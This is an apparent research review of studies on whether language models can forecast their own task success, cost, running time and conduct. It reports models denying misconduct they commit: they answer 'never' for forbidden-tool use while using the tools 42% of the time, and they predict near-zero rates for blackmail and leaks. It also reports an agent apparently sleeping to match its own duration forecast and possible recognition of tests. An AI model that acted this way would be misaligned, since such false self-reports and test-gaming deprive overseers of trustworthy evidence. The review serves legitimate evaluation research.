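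Information helped more in *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of household tasks. Eight recent models, all reasoning at high effort, controlled an agent in simulated rooms. A typical task was to mop up a stain and then sit down. In about half of the runs, the software interfered at least once, for instance by making the agent drop the mop. Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything. They then lowered their forecasts, and when they changed the content of a forecast, its accuracy rose by 36 to 59 percentage points on average.

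No model could have predicted the dropped mop, so missing information clearly accounts for some of the error. But even after the task, with the full history and the final view of the room, the models still overestimated what they had achieved. For example, one agent ate an aubergine and reported with 96 per cent confidence that it had made progress towards eating bread.

In long research tasks, early signs of uncertainty also predict failure poorly. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that such signs become informative only near the end, and that agents often switch search directions along the way.

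An agent's costs are hard to forecast because they depend on the steps it takes during the task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to predict how many tokens they would use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated. Input tokens, which include the files and tool results an agent reads, were harder to predict than the tokens it wrote. The most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs cost 30 times as much as others, so the task alone isn't enough to forecast the cost of a single run precisely.

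*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared three agents' forecasts of their own running time with separate runs that had no time limit. Across 222 tasks, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too high. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the true times. Sol's were about three times the true time on average, so a user could remove much of the error by dividing them by three. An earlier study, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), found that models did no better than chance at picking the longer of two tasks when the one that looked more complex was not necessarily slower.

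Running time also depends on how fast the hardware produces tokens, which a model can't work out from the task. Even after finishing, the agents needed clues such as timestamps to tell how long they had taken. Sol's estimates missed by a factor of 1.07 when it could continue from its own session, but by 5.4 when the researchers removed the clues. Astra could still follow an instruction to work for a given time, typically missing by a factor of 1.18. If such an agent can see its own forecast of the duration, it may be able to make the forecast come true by waiting. In 14 of 158 classifiable runs with a requested duration, Astra appeared to finish and then slept.

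### Asking models about their own conduct

Success and cost depend partly on factors outside the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied models' conduct more directly, using nine evaluations. Six covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to a user's objections, choosing answers the model believes are wrong to earn points, lying under pressure and using forbidden tools under pressure. Two measured how often a model acting as an airline's agent broke policy or transferred the customer to a human. The last placed models in staged scenarios where they could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die.

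Each evaluation has several conditions, and each condition has a measured rate. In the test of giving in, for example, each condition is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user disagrees. A good predictor should identify the subjects in which this happens most. The researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. If a predictor gave the same rate for every condition, they counted its correlation as zero.

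They compared fifteen prediction methods on twelve model entries: six small or medium-sized models, and three leading models that were each tested with and without reasoning. The table gives average correlations for the main methods.

| Information given | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
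| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, without asking any model | 0.53 |

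More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The score of 0.35 has a slight advantage because averaging many answers removes some of their noise. A fairer comparison is to score each model's answers about itself against every model's behaviour. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

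Such a result would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for instance, the share is 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for factual knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for the airline agent's policy violations.

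On the two airline measures, the models' answers about themselves had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for their answers about AI agents in general. The difference could reflect self-knowledge on the measures where there is most to know, but other models' answers about themselves did just as well (0.24 and 0.21), and each correlation is based on only seven conditions.

Models reliably predicted different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is desirable, they predicted higher rates for themselves. But asking about AI agents in general doesn't always produce a more accurate prediction. When asked how often they would choose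 wrong answers to earn points, models that saw only a description underestimated their own rate by 2 points on average, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the leading models' correlation was 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.17. A modest improvement is still possible. The study did not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

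### Is depth or information the problem?

The results for the three leading models help test the depth explanation. Blandfort and Pawar ran each model with reasoning off and with it set to low, and scored each version's predictions against its own behaviour. The table shows how the correlation changed when they turned reasoning on.

| Model | Description only, about itself | Exact items, about itself | Exact items, about AI agents in general |
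|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.16 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.10 | +0.19 | +0.28 |

Written reasoning helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek more with the question about AI agents in general than with the question about the model itself, and it helped Sonnet with neither. If a lack of depth were the main obstacle to self-prediction, reasoning should have helped most with the question about the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that reasoning improves how models work through the items but doesn't add self-knowledge.

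I think this is real evidence against depth as the main cause, but it is not decisive. A model can also predict others by simulating itself, so reasoning might improve both answers in the same way. There is some sign of this in how models predicted another named model's performance on factual questions. Their predictions matched their own performance (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Reasoning also changes what a model does, so its two versions had different behaviour to predict.

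The low reasoning setting matters most for long tasks. A few hundred tokens are enough to write out an answer to a quiz question and a response to the user's objection, but not to simulate a conversation in which the airline's agent can take up to 40 steps. Blandfort and Pawar suggest making models write their answer to an item before predicting their behaviour on it. This would properly test the depth explanation if the models also used high-effort reasoning, simulated each item several times, and answered the same question about AI agents in general as a control.

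When a question only describes a type of situation, the network has no specific prompt on which to simulate itself. For example, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" doesn't include a quiz question to answer. Even a network with unlimited layers would first have to invent typical cases, so limited depth can hardly be the obstacle.

Missing information also affects questions that include the exact test items when the test is a long interaction. In the airline agent and forbidden tools tests, the model saw only the opening, and self-prediction correlations were between 0.06 and 0.22. They were between 0.20 and 0.43 on five evaluations where the items contained everything relevant. But missing context can't explain the errors in the staged blackmail and leak scenarios, where models received the complete set of emails and still predicted a rate near zero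 almost every time. Those predictions were 33 points too low on average.

### Training on a record of one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether training can give models self-knowledge. They fine-tuned four models, each on its own rates of answering "yes" to groups of questions about its behaviour. The target was the difference between how often the model endorsed a behaviour when "yes" meant endorsing it and how often it endorsed the behaviour when "no" meant endorsing it. This difference varies much more between models than the plain rate of saying "yes".

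After training, the correlation between predicted and actual differences on new categories of question rose from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B. However, training also changed the behaviour being predicted, shifting the actual difference by only 0.04 on average for DeepSeek but by 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour again after training, or they may reward a model for accurately describing how it behaved before.

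A model's behaviour can also become easier to predict. After training, Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but Gemma had also become more typical, so the average behaviour of other models predicted it better by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect self-knowledge. All four models had some gain of this kind on demographic bias, but they did not improve broadly across the other evaluations.

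Another round of training used Binder and colleagues' method, with 30,000 questions about properties of single replies. Llama's accuracy on new questions of this type rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation for its reports about its general conduct rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the network computes a property of its next reply during the pass, so training only has to connect that property to an answer. No single pass computes how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Training can teach that rate as a fact about one family of questions, which would explain why the learning doesn't carry over to other families.

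### Knowing the situation and acting on it

A model may understand its situation and still forecast its action wrongly, because it doesn't always act on what it knows. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a text-based maze where gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal vectors to estimate where it represented itself in the maze, and its choices to infer how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action under those estimates minus the expected value of the action the model took.

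For example, suppose the vectors indicate an 80 per cent chance that the agent is beside the door and a 20 per cent chance that it is in the corridor. Moving up is worth 5 beside the door and 1 in the corridor, while moving left is worth 2 beside the door and 4 in the corridor. The expected value is 4.2 for moving up and 2.4 for moving left, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 1.8.

The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The researchers' estimates of its position also became less precise, so reasoning did not seem to work by giving the model a more precise representation of the maze. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall blocked its chosen direction, so a forecast that assumed sensible behaviour would have been wrong each time.

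The researchers could also change the decision by inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning that recommended its second choice. The preferred action switched in every case where the model gave its eventual action a probability below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where the probability was at least 95 per cent. Text from a tool or another person may have less influence than a sentence in the model's own reasoning, but if it has even part of this effect, a forecast made before it arrives will often be wrong.

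Single decisions are much more predictable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. The researchers then summarized a model's answers about each case with a single number z between 0 and 1, its inferred degree of belief, using

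log(P/(1 − P)) = α + β · log(z/(1 − z)),

where P is the probability of a "yes" decision, and α and β are constants for each question. A higher belief always makes "yes" more likely, and a large β makes the model switch sharply at a threshold.

For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from one group of answers correctly ranked about 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases on the other questions. A single stated probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance above chance. A developer can therefore learn a lot about whether such a model would recommend a kidney test by asking it how likely the disease is.

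This doesn't contradict the poor results for self-description, because the probability concerns the patient, not the model's own conduct, and the model sees the same facts when it states the probability as when it decides. The model also has no misconduct to deny. Smolin and Wilder did not test whether another model's probability would predict the decisions equally well, so their result does not show privileged access. When two of the models reasoned before answering, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning the model happened to write. A belief stated in one conversation is therefore a weaker guide to a decision in another.

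### What a developer can infer

A model's general promise of good conduct is weak evidence of how it will behave. In the test of forbidden tools, every model given only a description answered "never" in every condition, although the measured rates of use averaged 42 per cent. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a new agent will misuse its tools under pressure at 30 per cent. If agents that would misuse them and agents that wouldn't both answer "never", the developer's estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

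Models' answers can still help a developer decide which situations to test first. It works better to show the actual items and ask what a capable AI agent would do, because the ranking is about as good and the answers are less biased in the model's favour. Measurements of similar models are better still. At a correlation of 0.53, they account for about 28 per cent of the variation between conditions, compared with about 6 per cent for a model's own predictions from the items. But measurements of other models can't show what is unusual about the new one, which may be what the developer most needs to know.

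Developers can correct forecasts of success for overconfidence, but the correction won't make the forecasts better at separating good attempts from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues could adjust GPT's estimates to match its success rate almost perfectly. An agent that forecasts 35 per cent before every task also matches a success rate of 35 per cent, but its forecasts don't help a person choose which repairs to check. Telling GPT to look for bugs lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad repairs. The same instruction lowered Claude's and Gemini's estimates more for bad repairs, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

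Test results are limited evidence of how a model will behave in deployment. Blandfort and Pawar ran staged scenarios with blackmail and leaks 20 times for each of 24 conditions, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in any of them. If the 480 runs were independent, this would put the true rate of harmful behaviour in those scenarios below about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the researchers could not rule out that the models recognized the scenarios as tests, and the bound does not apply to situations a model takes to be real.
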